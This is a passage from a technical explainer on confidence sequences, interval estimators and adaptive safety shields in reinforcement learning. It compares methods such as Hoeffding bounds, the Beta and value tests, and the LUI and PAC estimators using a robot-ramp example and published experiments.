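If the designers plan for m crossings, they can set g = √( 8 ln(2/δ)/m ). At n = m, the formula then gives exactly Hoeffding's margin, √( ln(2/δ)/(2m) ). **The fixed-sample Hoeffding interval at the planned sample size is thus already part of a confidence sequence.** If they plan for 185 crossings, they get the same margin of 0.10 at that point, and they may also look earlier or continue afterwards. At any other sample size, the interval is wider than a Hoeffding interval planned for that size. After 100 crossings, for example, the margin is 0.142 instead of 0.136. It never falls below 0.050, however much data arrives.

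### Mixtures, stitching and bets

Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced confidence sequences in 1967. Robbins and his collaborators later developed mixtures, which let the margin keep shrinking toward zero. The gambler divides the euro among many values of g at the start and bets each part separately. Large values of g do well early on, and small ones do well later. An average of test supermartingales is also a test supermartingale, so Ville's inequality still applies. The Beta test is a mixture too, because its formula for M gives the wealth of a gambler who spreads the euro evenly over all predictions u between 0 and 1 and never changes them.

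Howard, Ramdas and colleagues study mixtures with a normal distribution over g in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018). The designers can tune the mixture to be tightest at a chosen sample size m. For δ = 0.05, the margin at m crossings is about 12% wider than that of a single Hoeffding interval planned for m. At 100 times as many crossings, it is about 31% wider than that of a Hoeffding interval planned for that larger number. The guess at the sample size can therefore be far off without making the interval much wider, particularly if the guess is too low.

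The same paper gives another construction, called stitching. It divides the run into epochs, such as crossings 1, 2–3, 4–7 and 8–15, each twice as long as the one before. Every epoch gets a share of δ and its own value of g, chosen to be nearly optimal within the epoch. Ville's inequality covers all the looks within an epoch, so only the epochs have to share δ. For slip data, one of the resulting margins is

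0.85 · √( ( ln ln(2n) + 0.72 ln(10.4/δ) ) / n ).

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas let the gambler adjust the bets as the data come in. If each outcome x lies between 0 and 1, a bet of size b multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + b(x − q). When the mean is q, this factor has an expected value of exactly 1, whereas Hoeffding's is usually below 1 and so wastes some of the evidence. If the outcomes are only 0 or 1, choosing b = (u − q)/(q(1 − q)) makes the factor equal to the likelihood ratio with prediction u. Betting then improves on Hoeffding as much as the Beta test does, but it also works for quantities with many possible values, such as rewards. Cao and colleagues use factors of this form to monitor a learned safety certificate during operation, and raise an alarm when their product reaches 1/δ.

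The next table shows how these constructions would affect opening the ramp if exactly 10% of crossings end in a slip, λ is 0.2 and δ is 0.05. The crossing counts go up in steps of ten so that the number of slips is always a whole number.

| Interval | Valid at | Crossings needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | one planned count | 70 |
| Beta test, uniform prior | every count | 160 |
| Hoeffding | one planned count | 190 |
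| Hoeffding with one g, tuned to 185 crossings | every count | 190 |
| Normal mixture, tuned to 100 crossings | every count | 240 |
| Clopper–Pearson with quadratic spending | every count | 390 |
| Stitched Hoeffding | every count | 420 |
| Hoeffding with quadratic spending | every count | 890 |

Clopper–Pearson needs more than five times as much data when δ is divided over every count. The Beta test gives the same kind of guarantee with a little over twice as much data. The stitched interval needs less than half as many crossings as Hoeffding's formula with quadratic spending, although both allow for the most variable outcomes.

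### Why the width contains log log n

The double logarithm in the stitched margin comes from the number of epochs. If each epoch is twice as long as the last, n crossings fall into about log₂ n epochs. The k-th epoch gets a share of δ proportional to 1/k^1.4, so the current epoch's share is proportional to 1/(log₂ n)^1.4. The width depends on the logarithm of this share, which contributes a term proportional to log log n.

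This term, ln ln(2n), grows extremely slowly, from 1.67 after 100 crossings to 3.34 after a trillion. Over that range, the ratio of the stitched margin to 1/√n rises by only 14%. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas note that log log n is about 5.2 when n is 10⁸⁰.

The law of the iterated logarithm implies that no confidence sequence can shrink faster than this rate in the long run. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) states this limit and adds that a sequence that is tighter at large sample sizes must be looser at small ones, because all its intervals share one failure probability.

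The Beta test and the normal mixture have margins of order √( log n / n ), slightly worse than the optimal rate, but this makes no practical difference on the ramp. At a slip rate of 10%, the stitched margin becomes narrower than the Beta test's only after more than 10²⁴ crossings, mostly because the Beta test exploits the low variance. Even when both bounds assume the worst variance, Howard and colleagues find that a normal mixture tuned to 300 observations stays tighter than the stitched bound over about three orders of magnitude. They advise against the stitched formula in practice unless a simple expression is essential.

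### Several outcomes at once

Most actions have more than two possible outcomes. A separate interval for each would require dividing the pair's share of δ among them. Theorem 5 of Kueffner and colleagues avoids this by testing a whole distribution Q over next states. The gambler predicts a probability u(r) for every possible next state r, and when r occurs, the money changes by the factor u(r)/Q(r). If Q is the true distribution, the expected factor is

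Σ Q(r) · u(r)/Q(r) = Σ u(r) = 1,

so M(Q) is a test martingale. The confidence set contains every distribution Q with M(Q) ≤ 1/δ. It is a rounded region around the observed frequencies, where separate intervals would give a box with corners.

A shield does not need to list this set. It needs the largest expected risk Σ Q(r)V(r) for any Q in the set, where V(r) is the worst-case risk from r onwards. Theorem 6 solves this problem, and the paper calls the resulting method the value test. In the version for an upper bound, if every possible outcome has occurred and the values V(r) are not all equal, the worst distribution has the form

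Q(r) proportional to N(r) / (η − V(r)),

where N(r) is the number of times the action led to r, and η is a single number larger than every V(r). Lowering η shifts probability towards the dangerous outcomes, and a program uses bisection to find the η at which M(Q) reaches exactly 1/δ.

The ramp from the first section has three outcomes: the stairwell with risk 1, the ledge with risk 0.5 and the workbench with risk 0. If 100 crossings ended at the stairwell 10 times, the ledge 20 times and the workbench 70 times, the observed frequencies give an expected risk of 0.20. With δ = 0.05 and a uniform prior over all distributions, η is about 1.50, and the worst distribution gives the three outcomes probabilities of 0.232, 0.231 and 0.538. The upper bound on the risk is then 0.347. The sorting procedure gives 0.358 with three separate Beta intervals, each using a third of δ. The difference is small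 here because only three outcomes share δ.

The guarantee covers all possible values V at the same time. A bound that held only for a V chosen in advance would not apply, because V is an estimate that depends on data from later states and changes with every round of value iteration.

When Kueffner and colleagues apply these tests to a whole MDP, every visit to a pair updates that pair's test. Value iteration can use the result immediately, without first collecting a round of data and rebuilding the whole model.

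### How many samples the new intervals save

Kueffner and colleagues first compared the methods on single distributions with 2, 5, 10 or 50 outcomes and shapes ranging from nearly uniform to one dominant outcome. For each class they generated 20 random distributions and 40 random sets of values V, drew 100,000 samples per distribution, and measured the width of the 90% confidence interval for the expected value. The value test's intervals were always among the narrowest. They were sometimes narrower than Clopper–Pearson intervals that used all of δ at a single time, because Clopper–Pearson still had to divide δ among the outcomes. The researchers also used statistical tests to check that each method was correct at least as often as promised.

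Their main experiment measured how many samples a program needs to estimate the highest probability of reaching a goal in an unknown MDP. The models came from standard benchmark collections, had between 62 and 345,120 states, and included network protocols, a firewire connection and a version of Pacman. The required precision ranged from 0.05 to a very loose 0.9. They ran each of 320 combinations of model and method ten times, with a limit of 120 seconds per run, and averaged the sample counts.

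This experiment did not use a shield. While sampling, the program chose the actions that looked most likely to reach the goal, and it could enter unsafe states. A shield would restrict which state-action pairs the agent could visit, and it may block the pairs whose intervals matter most. The results therefore show how much data each method needs when sampling is unrestricted, but not how soon a shield would open a ramp.

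A method's score is the geometric mean, over all models, of the number of samples it needed divided by the number the best method needed on the same model. A time-out counted as twice the worst method's result, and all results below 100 samples counted as equal. "Bernstein" in the table refers to bounds that use the observed variance.

| Method | Where it divides δ over time | Score |
|---|---|---|
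| Value test | no division needed | 1.3 |
| Beta test | no division needed | 1.5 |
| Clopper–Pearson, halving δ at each look, ever longer gaps | visits to each pair | 1.6 |
| Betting Bernstein | no division needed | 1.8 |
| Stitched Bernstein | epochs for each pair | 2.0 |
| Stitched Hoeffding | epochs for each pair | 2.2 |
| Hoeffding, quadratic spending | visits to each pair | 3.3 |
| Hoeffding, quadratic spending | rounds of simulation | 6.8 |
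| Betting Hoeffding | no division needed | 11 |
| Hoeffding, halving δ | rounds of simulation | 22 |
| Reimplemented method of Ashok and colleagues (2019) | rounds of simulation | 50 |

The paper highlights a fiftyfold reduction in samples compared with the 2019 method. That score of 50 is relative to the best method on each model, so the value test itself reduces samples by a factor of 50/1.3, or about 38.

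Better statistics for single pairs account for only a small part of this. The 2019 method is much like the one that scored 22, but its rounds are a thousand times as long. Quadratic spending, with rounds that grow more slowly, lowers the score to 6.8. Dividing δ over each pair's visits and updating the bounds continuously, while keeping Hoeffding's formula, lowers it to 3.3. Replacing that formula with the value test lowers it by a further factor of about 2.5.

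Some results go against the general trend. The Clopper–Pearson method with halving beat the stitched and betting sequences, even though it uses a plain union bound. The gaps between its looks keep growing, which avoids the problem that makes halving fail on an evenly spaced grid. The betting version of Hoeffding's inequality did worse than simple spending, even though it is a proper confidence sequence.

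The value test's score is 1.3, or 1.1 without the one model on which it timed out. Its largest gains came where actions had several outcomes. In a pursuit game averaging almost three outcomes per action, the value test needed about 317,000 samples, compared with 1.35 million for the Beta test and 10 million for the 2019 method. In the firewire model, where nearly all actions have a single outcome, the Beta test needed slightly fewer samples than the value test, about 123,000 compared with 139,000.

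## A shield recomputed every thousand episodes

The adaptive shield of Brorholt and colleagues has all the difficulties described so far. The agent starts without data, collects data under the shield, and receives a new shield every thousand episodes. The system uses neither confidence spending nor a confidence sequence.

*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) describes an earlier system that also rebuilds its shield after each batch of episodes. That system learns the transition graph along with the probabilities, and its first shield allows every action. Brorholt and colleagues assume that the graph is known, and their default shield initially treats every untested outcome as if its probability could be as high as 1.

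They want a final policy that meets the risk limit, a high reward, and few violations during training. The third goal conflicts with the other two because finding a faster or safer route requires trying actions whose risk is still unknown.

### One run of the algorithm

The agent learns by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run reward for every state-action pair and corrects one entry after each step. A run goes as follows:

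1. The algorithm starts with an empty reward table and a visit count of zero for every pair.
2. Before the first episode, and then after every u episodes, an estimator turns the counts into an MDP or an interval MDP. The model checker PRISM computes the risk of each action over the next h steps, assuming the safest available behaviour afterwards.
3. The new shield allows every action whose risk is at most λ. In a state where no action qualifies, it allows the safest one and any others within a tolerance κ of it.
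4. At each step, with probability 0.95, the agent takes the allowed action with the highest estimated reward. Otherwise it picks at random from all actions, including those the shield blocks.
5. The algorithm adds the observed transition to the counts and corrects the reward table.

By default u is 1,000, λ is 0.05, κ is 0.01 and h is 100.

The third and fourth steps limit what any confidence interval can achieve in this system. The fallback in the third step permits actions above the limit, and the shield uses it most of the time at the start. With no data, the worst-case probability of a bad outcome is close to 1 for nearly every action. Nearly all actions are therefore within 0.01 of the safest, and the fallback can allow them. As a result, the first thousand episodes are close to unshielded wherever the outcomes are uncertain.

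The random choices in the fourth step continue throughout training. An episode of 100 steps contains five random choices on average, and only 0.6% of such episodes contain none. A random choice can select an action with a risk of 1 even if the shield's estimate of that risk is exact. So better intervals could make each shield correct but could not keep the training episodes within λ.

### Three estimators

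Brorholt and colleagues take all three estimators from Suilen and colleagues. The first, MAP (maximum a posteriori), gives a single probability for each transition. It adds w − 1 imaginary observations of every possible outcome to the counts and takes the resulting frequency. The experiments use w = 10, so 10 slips in 100 crossings give an estimate of (10 + 9)/(100 + 18) = 0.161.

The second, PAC (probably approximately correct), builds its intervals the same way as the offline shield of Galesloot and colleagues. It puts Hoeffding's margin around the MAP estimate and divides δ among the uncertain transitions.

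The third and default estimator is LUI, short for linearly updating intervals. It begins with a prior interval [a, b] for each transition and a prior strength between n₁ and n₂, which says how many observations the prior is worth. After N visits, k of which led to the outcome in question, the new interval runs from

(n₂a + k)/(n₂ + N) to (n₂b + k)/(n₂ + N).

If an observed frequency falls outside its prior interval, the smaller strength n₁ replaces n₂, which gives the data more weight. The interval can then move outside the old one, or even widen, so later data can correct a wrong interval. The rule comes from Walter and Augustin's *Imprecision and Prior-Data Conflict in Generalized Bayesian Inference* (2009). Suilen and colleagues added an optional cap on the strength, which lets the interval track a changing environment.

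Brorholt and colleagues set the strengths to 5 and 10. If the prior interval covers practically everything from 0 to 1, the lower end is the slip frequency after adding ten imaginary safe crossings, and the upper end is the frequency after adding ten imaginary slips.

The estimators behave differently on the ramp. Suppose the model has 4,000 uncertain transitions, as it would with 400 states, five actions and two outcomes per action. Suppose also that δ is 0.1, as in the paper, and that PAC uses the same imaginary observations as MAP. The last column assumes that exactly 10% of crossings end in a slip.

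| Estimator | Estimate after 10 slips in 100 crossings | Crossings needed to open the ramp at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| MAP | 0.161 | about 54 |
| LUI | 0.091 to 0.182 | 80 |
| PAC | 0 to 0.399 | 700 |

The default configuration combines LUI with a robust shield, but the experiments also include optimistic shields.

### Five environments

Brorholt and colleagues tested 21 configurations and repeated each run 100 times. The table describes the environments and gives the default configuration's results. The reward is an average over 1,000 evaluation episodes per policy. PRISM calculated the risk of each final policy from the true model, so the risk figures have no sampling error for a given policy, unlike those from the 15 evaluation episodes of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues.

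| Environment | States | Danger | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | another plane that changes altitude at random | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Antlion | 400 | slipping towards a predator, more likely close to it | 5.27 | 4.5% |
| Sinkholes | 400 | slipping into holes on the way to several goals | 57.05 | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 202 | a rewarding but risky road, followed for 100 steps | 5.12 | 0.0% |
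| Gravity | 2,000 | being dragged into a gravity well near the checkpoints | 8.27 | 3.9% |

The shield makes the largest difference in the last two environments. Without one, the agent's final policy violates the specification in 40.1% of crossroads episodes and 99.2% of gravity episodes. The training reward includes a penalty for violations, but the frequent gains in the reward table outweigh it. In gravity, not knowing the probabilities also lowers the reward. With a shield computed from the true model, which the paper calls the oracle, the agent earns a reward of 19.86 with 4.5% unsafe episodes. That is more than twice its reward with the adaptive shield, at a similar risk.

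During training, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations as the oracle in most environments. Its first update tended to lower the reward in antlion, sinkholes and gravity. The shield changes so much at that point that the agent in effect faces a new environment and has to relearn its policy.

After one or two updates, the shield usually found actions within the limit in every environment except aircraft, where the randomly moving plane takes more data to learn than a stationary predator or hole. With PAC, the shield sometimes found none in the other environments either, because the intervals stayed too wide.

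The horizon h matters as much as the statistics, because even perfect confidence intervals would not help a shield whose horizon ends before the danger. In crossroads, a shield with a horizon of at most 75 steps lets the agent choose the risky road, and the final policy is unsafe in 40.1% of episodes. With a horizon of 100 steps, no episodes are unsafe. In gravity, lengthening the horizon from 6 to 200 steps reduces the share of unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but it also reduces the reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

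The results do not test the intervals. A guarantee with δ = 0.1 and λ = 0.05 would mean that the shield is wrong in at most one run in ten. An average risk of 3.9% does not show whether this holds, because it could come from 100 policies with a risk near 4%, or from four with a risk near 100% and 96 with none. Brorholt and colleagues knew the true probabilities and measured the estimates' average error, but they do not report how often the intervals contained the true values.

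### What the PAC intervals guarantee

PAC is the only one of the three estimators with a finite-sample guarantee. For a single shield, with visit counts fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound imply that all the intervals are correct with probability at least 0.9, apart from the shift caused by the imaginary observations.

The algorithm recomputes the shield every u episodes and allows each new set of intervals the full error probability δ. A run of 10,000 episodes with u = 1,000 includes ten computations. The first uses no data, so nine sets of intervals can be wrong. With δ = 0.1, the union bound limits the probability that at least one set is wrong to 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, so it guarantees only a 10% chance that all nine are correct.

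Dividing δ by nine would restore the 90%, and it costs little. Brorholt and colleagues do not calculate the cost, but it follows from Hoeffding's formula. With 4,000 transitions, the half-width after N visits changes from

√( ln(2 · 4,000/0.1) / (2N) ) = √( 11.29/(2N) )

to √( 13.49/(2N) ). The intervals become 9.3% wider, or equivalently the shield needs 19% more visits for the same precision. With u = 250 there are 39 sets of intervals based on data, and dividing δ by 39 widens them by 15%.

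This division accounts for the repeated computations, but the visit counts still depend on the policy. UCRL2's union bound over all possible counts accounts for both. If an episode lasts 100 steps, no pair can have more than a million visits in the run, so the bound divides each interval's share of δ by a million. This makes the intervals 49% wider and multiplies the required visits by 2.2. Because these intervals are valid at every count, δ doesn't have to be divided again over the nine updates. A confidence sequence would also be valid at every count and would require less data.

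The gap in the proof probably caused few errors in practice. With δ split 4,000 ways, Hoeffding's margin is at least 4.75 standard deviations. By a normal approximation, an interval centred on the observed frequency misses about two times in a million, while its share of δ is 25 in a million. Even if all 4,000 transitions had probability 1/2, nine sets of intervals would have a combined failure probability of about 0.07. This estimate treats the counts as fixed, but it suggests that the failure probability for the whole run stays near or below the intended 0.1.

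A mistake in the formula would matter much more. The paper's half-width appears to be ln(2/δ_T)/(2N), without the square root, where N is the number of visits and δ_T is the share of δ for one transition. After 100 visits this gives 0.056 instead of 0.238. It also shrinks as 1/N, while the random error in a frequency shrinks only as 1/√N, so the interval would eventually miss the true probability most of the time.

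If the root is missing, it is probably a misprint rather than an error in the program. Without the root, the PAC intervals would be about 11.3/N wide, almost the same as LUI's 10/(N + 10). PAC would then need hardly any more data than LUI, yet Brorholt and colleagues attribute PAC's failures to its need for more data.

Suilen and colleagues misapplied the same formula in the 2022 version of their paper, where they divided the half-width, rather than the error rate, by the number of transitions. With 4,000 transitions, 100 visits and their error rate of 0.01, this mistake gives a half-width of 0.00004 instead of 0.26. They fixed the formula in a corrected version and acknowledged the mistake in a footnote.

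### LUI becomes less reliable with more data

Most of the paper's results come from LUI, whose intervals have no such guarantee. Suilen and colleagues cite a result from Walter and Augustin that the intervals converge to the true probabilities as the number of visits goes to infinity. That result does not establish how often an interval contains the true probability after 100 or 1,000 visits.

LUI's intervals have the flaw that a missing square root would give PAC. With the default strengths they are 10/(N + 10) wide, so ten times the data makes them almost ten times narrower. The observed frequency becomes only about three times as accurate. **The intervals therefore miss the true probability more often as the data accumulate.**

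The table shows this for a ramp with a true slip probability of 0.10. The number of crossings is fixed in advance, so neither the policy nor repeated looks at the data can be the cause. The first row uses exact binomial probabilities, and the others use a close approximation.

| Crossings | Width of the LUI interval | Whole interval below 0.10 | Whole interval above 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.091 | 0.003% | 30% |
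| 1,000 | 0.0099 | 16% | 43% |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 38% | 48% |

Only the errors in the third column are dangerous, because there the shield underestimates the worst case. They are very rare at first, because ten imaginary slips raise the estimate a lot when the sample is small. Later they are common but small. After 10,000 crossings, the observed frequency is typically off by 0.003, which changes the shield's decision only if the true risk is very close to the limit. But a shield adds up such errors over many transitions and up to 100 steps, and nothing in the method bounds the total.

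Confidence spending cannot repair LUI, because its formula contains no δ to divide. A designer who wants a guarantee has to replace the estimator.

LUI has still done well in experiments. Suilen and colleagues compared LUI, PAC, MAP and intervals from UCRL2 on six environments, including the aircraft problem, with 100 repetitions each. LUI was the first to find an optimal policy in all six. They also checked whether each policy did at least as well in the true environment as its model predicted. MAP was the most prone to overestimate performance, while the three interval methods were usually conservative.

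### What blocking does to the data

The estimator determines how counts become intervals. The shield also affects the counts, since the agent collects little or no further data on a blocked action.

Take a ramp with a true slip probability of 0.10 and a shield that simply compares the observed frequency with λ = 0.2. After five crossings it blocks the ramp for good if the robot has slipped two or more times. Otherwise the robot crosses 1,000 times in total. The probability of blocking is

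1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 · 0.1 · 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.081.

If the shield blocks the ramp, the final estimate is at least 0.4 and averages 0.42. If not, the estimate averages almost exactly 0.10. The overall average is

0.081 · 0.422 + 0.919 · 0.0999 ≈ 0.126,

so the final estimate is about a quarter too high on average. The cause is that a robot with bad luck at the start never gets the chance to average it out, whereas good luck at the start is diluted by 995 more crossings.

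This is an instance of a general result. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that sample means are too low on average if the collection procedure meets certain natural conditions. In their example, a clinical trial gives more patients the treatments that look promising early on, and the observed effects then underestimate the true effect of every treatment, even the best. The ramp fits this pattern if we score a safe crossing as 1 and a slip as 0, because the average score is then 0.874 instead of 0.90.

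*Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) extends this to common learning algorithms. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown average rewards. The paper proves that at any time fixed in advance, the sample mean of each option is biased downwards under three standard strategies: choosing the best option so far, choosing the option with the highest upper confidence bound, and Thompson sampling, which chooses each option with the probability that it is the best. In a simulation of 200 steps, repeated 10,000 times, the bias appears for all three options.

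The fixed time matters because the estimated risk of the same ramp can be biased in either direction, depending on when it is taken. When a shield admits an action, the estimate tends to be too low, because a lucky streak triggers the admission. At the end of training, the estimate averaged over many runs tends to be too high, because the unlucky runs stopped early.

### Bias and coverage are separate questions

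As in the example of the stiff door, a biased estimate does not make the confidence intervals invalid, because the small samples that cause the bias also have wide intervals. Suppose the designers in the five-crossing example compute a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval at the end. If the ramp was blocked after two slips in five crossings, the interval runs from 0.053 to 0.853 and contains the true value. A five-crossing interval misses the true value only after three or more slips, which has a probability of 0.9%. The interval after 1,000 crossings misses at most 5% of the time. The final interval therefore misses at most 5.9% of the time, although the estimate is off by a quarter on average.

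Conversely, LUI shows that with 1,000 crossings planned in advance, the observed frequency is unbiased, but the interval around it misses the true probability 59% of the time.

A robust shield's safety proof requires only coverage. Nie and colleagues propose a method for reducing the bias, but reducing it would not make a shield's guarantee valid. In the ramp example the bias is conservative, because it makes the average estimated risk too high.

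Even when the intervals are valid, blocking an action stops the robot from collecting more data on it. An interval from 0.053 to 0.853 is correct, but the robust shield blocks the ramp because of its upper end. If the robot never crosses again, the interval stays correct but too wide to be useful.

### Errors that correct themselves and errors that last

Whether the agent discovers a shield's error depends on whether the shield wrongly admits an action or wrongly blocks one. Suppose the shield wrongly admits a ramp with a slip probability of 0.25 when λ is 0.2, and the agent prefers the ramp for its reward. With one choice between two actions per episode and 5% random choices, the robot crosses in 97.5% of episodes. By the next update it has about 975 new crossings, enough to expose the error, but by then it has fallen about 244 times. Updating every 250 episodes would reduce the falls before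 the next update to about 61.

Suppose the shield wrongly blocks a ramp with a slip probability of 0.10. The robot then crosses it only by random choice, in 2.5% of episodes. It gets about 25 new crossings between updates, so it gathers evidence against a wrongful block 39 times more slowly than against a wrongful admission. Without random choices outside the shield, it would gather none.

Brorholt and colleagues observed this kind of lock-in in the aircraft environment, where a robust shield did not lead to safer policies even though it should be the more cautious kind. They think the agent first finds an imperfect route and visits it often, which narrows the intervals along it. The other routes keep their wide intervals, so their worst-case estimates are poor. The shield then keeps the agent on the familiar route even if an unexplored one is safer. An optimistic shield lets the agent try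 the alternatives until its experience suggests they are unsafe.

The fallback strengthens the effect, and in aircraft the shield used it most of the time. For example, suppose the limit is λ = 0.05 and a robot has slipped on 100 of 1,000 crossings of one ramp and 1 of 25 crossings of another. LUI gives risk intervals of 0.099 to 0.109 for the first ramp and 0.029 to 0.314 for the second. Both upper bounds exceed the limit, so the robust shield falls back on the ramp with the lower upper bound and allows only the first. If the observed frequencies are about right, this forces the robot onto a ramp more than twice as dangerous as the other. An optimistic shield would compare the lower bounds and allow only the second ramp.

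Both intervals in this example could be correct. The shield's worst-case estimate combines an action's risk with the uncertainty about that risk, and the fallback picks the action with the lowest combined value.

In Suilen and colleagues' experiments, the agent keeps returning to uncertain actions because it explores according to the best case that the intervals allow. It uses the worst case only to compute the policy it reports. In a chain of 30 states where a wrong action usually sends the agent back to the start, both LUI and PAC chose badly after about five runs but found the optimal policy within about 100. The agent had no shield, so a bad early estimate could not stop it from collecting the data that would correct that estimate.

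### How often to recompute

The effect of the update delay u gives more evidence on lock-in. Each cell in the following table shows the final policy's reward and percentage of unsafe episodes, using LUI and a robust shield. The second column gives the number of shields computed from data in a run of 10,000 episodes. Crossroads is omitted because its reward was 5.12 with 0.0% unsafe episodes at every delay.

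| u | Shields based on data | Aircraft | Antlion | Sinkholes | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 39 | 14.94, 12.9% | −10.74, 9.7% | 78.71, 5.4% | −2.32, 0.0% |
| 500 | 19 | 14.99, 10.5% | −10.46, 11.0% | 84.78, 4.1% | 2.95, 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 9 | 14.89, 8.3% | 5.27, 4.5% | 57.05, 3.6% | 8.27, 3.9% |
| 1,500 | 6 | 14.81, 7.8% | 6.17, 3.7% | 54.40, 3.6% | 11.02, 3.5% |
| 2,000 | 4 | 14.72, 7.0% | 6.06, 4.0% | 57.93, 3.6% | 12.92, 8.2% |

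Brorholt and colleagues conclude that the delay between shield updates matters but that no single value is best everywhere. In aircraft, more frequent updates are associated with a more dangerous final policy. In antlion they severely reduce the reward, and in gravity they lower it steadily. Sinkholes is the exception, with its highest rewards at the two shortest delays.

The agent may earn so much less reward in antlion and gravity because the shield blocks actions too early. With u = 250, the first shield based on data comes after 250 episodes, when the agent has seen little, and it restricts exploration from then on. With u = 2,000, the agent has 2,000 episodes under the permissive initial shield. Repeated looks at the data could explain a rise in risk, since every new shield is another chance to admit a bad action, but they don't explain the lower reward.

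The experiment changes the number of shields and the length of the nearly unshielded first phase together, so it cannot separate their effects. Holding the first phase at 1,000 episodes and varying only the later updates would separate them. The table also leaves out violations during training, and a longer first phase presumably causes more of them.

### Exploring outside the shield

The algorithm guards against lasting errors by sometimes choosing randomly among all actions, including those the shield forbids. Brorholt and colleagues compared this with a variant that picks random actions only from those the shield allows. That variant's agent eventually stopped trying new actions once the shield had found one acceptable route. This did not matter in some environments, where the first route was good enough, but in antlion and gravity the agent missed better routes.

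A map of where the agent went in antlion shows that the defence is limited. With LUI and PAC, the agent reached the goal along a few narrow paths, while under the oracle's shield it moved more freely around its route. With MAP it hardly left the area around the start, perhaps because nine imaginary observations of every outcome make each untried step look likely to end near the predator.

Such exploration does not invalidate the intervals, because the tape argument also covers random choices. However, exploration causes more violations. In 10,000 episodes, a robot that takes a blocked ramp 2.5% of the time crosses it about 250 times and falls about 25 times if the slip probability is 0.10.

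How soon the shield opens the ramp depends on the estimator. If the robot slips on exactly 10% of its crossings and λ is 0.2, LUI needs 80 crossings, so the shield opens the ramp at the update after 4,000 episodes. By then the robot has fallen about ten times. In a model with 4,000 uncertain transitions, PAC needs 700 crossings. The robot crosses in 2.5% of episodes, so this takes 28,000 episodes, and a run of 10,000 would end with the ramp still blocked.

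Brorholt and colleagues suggest two improvements for future work. One is to favour rarely tried actions instead of choosing uniformly at random, so that each risky step yields more information. The other is to start with an optimistic shield and tighten the limit as training goes on. More of the early errors would then be wrongful admissions, which the agent discovers quickly, but the agent would also fall more often at the start of training.

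## Testing each new shield on fresh data

Brorholt and colleagues use the same transitions to build each new shield and to justify it. A system can instead build a shield from one set of data and test it on another. Safe policy improvement has long used this idea. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020), for example, sets data aside for one safety test of one new policy. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a shield that grows as the agent learns.

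### Safe sets without visit counts

The designers' agent moves through continuous states, such as a car's position and velocity. It almost never returns to exactly the same state, so visit counts are of little use. The designers instead assume a linear MDP, the kind of model in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2019). They describe each state-action pair by d known numbers, called features. The probability of landing in any given set of states is a weighted sum of these features. The weights are unknown but the same for all pairs, so data from one pair help to estimate the probabilities for others. A finite MDP is the special case with one feature per pair, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others.

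The shield relies on a probabilistic controlled invariant set. From every state in such a set, the agent can stay inside the set for the next h steps with probability at least 1 − λ. A robot sliding towards the stairwell too fast to stop is still in the safe region because it has not fallen yet, but its state does not belong to an invariant set. *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets* (2019) introduced these sets for known transition probabilities. To find the largest one, a program starts with the whole safe region and removes every state from which no policy can keep the agent in the region with high enough probability. It then repeats this with the smaller region until it finds no more states to remove.

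When the probabilities are unknown, Hashimoto and colleagues estimate the probability of staying inside by least squares, subtract a margin βσ(s,a), and use the result as a lower bound. The factor σ is large for pairs whose features are poorly represented in the data, and β depends on the failure probability. In a finite MDP, σ(s,a) is 1/√(N(s,a) + 1), so the margin shrinks as the visit count grows, as usual.

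### From proposal to deployment

The designers have to supply a first safe set. After that, each update has five steps:

1. The agent learns for a fixed number of steps under the current shield, which replaces any blocked action with an allowed one. The algorithm adds every transition to a growing dataset.
2. From this dataset, the algorithm computes a tentative safe set by removing states as described above.
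3. It holds the tentative set back and collects certification rollouts, which are new runs from fresh starting states under a fixed policy. The agent does not learn from them.
4. Using only the certification data, the algorithm computes new lower bounds on the probability of staying inside the tentative set. The set passes this inclusion test if the bound is at least 1 − λ for every state in it.
5. If the set passes, the algorithm deploys it with a map of the safe actions in each state. This map also comes from the certification data. If the set fails, the old shield stays in place.

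An optional rule also rejects any new set that does not contain all of the old one, so that noise in the estimates cannot shrink the shield. But if the algorithm accepts a state by mistake, the rule prevents any later update from removing it.

### Why the test is valid

The tentative set depends on the learning data through the agent's policy, the old shield and the repeated removal of states. But the algorithm finishes computing the set before it uses any certification outcome. Given the earlier data, the set and the certification sample size are therefore both fixed, so a bound that requires this applies.

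If the certification bounds are correct and the set passes, the agent can stay inside with probability at least 1 − λ from every state in the set. So a bad set can pass only if the bounds are wrong, which happens with probability at most δ. The share of bad sets among those that pass can still be higher than δ, because if every proposal were bad, every accepted set would be bad.

*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) simulates the effect of choosing and testing with the same data. The simulation generates data for 100 equally good candidates and picks the one with the lowest estimated error threshold. The target miss rate is 10%. The average miss rate was 15.9% when the threshold came from the data used for the choice, and 9.9% when it came from fresh data.

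Some shields can be built and certified from the same data. Confidence intervals for transition probabilities describe the environment, so if they are correct, they are correct for every shield computed from them. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, prove this for a shield around software agents, which they build and certify from the same logs. The regression bound of Hashimoto and colleagues covers only the probability of staying in one fixed set, so it does not apply to a set chosen from the same data.

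### Dependence within the certification data

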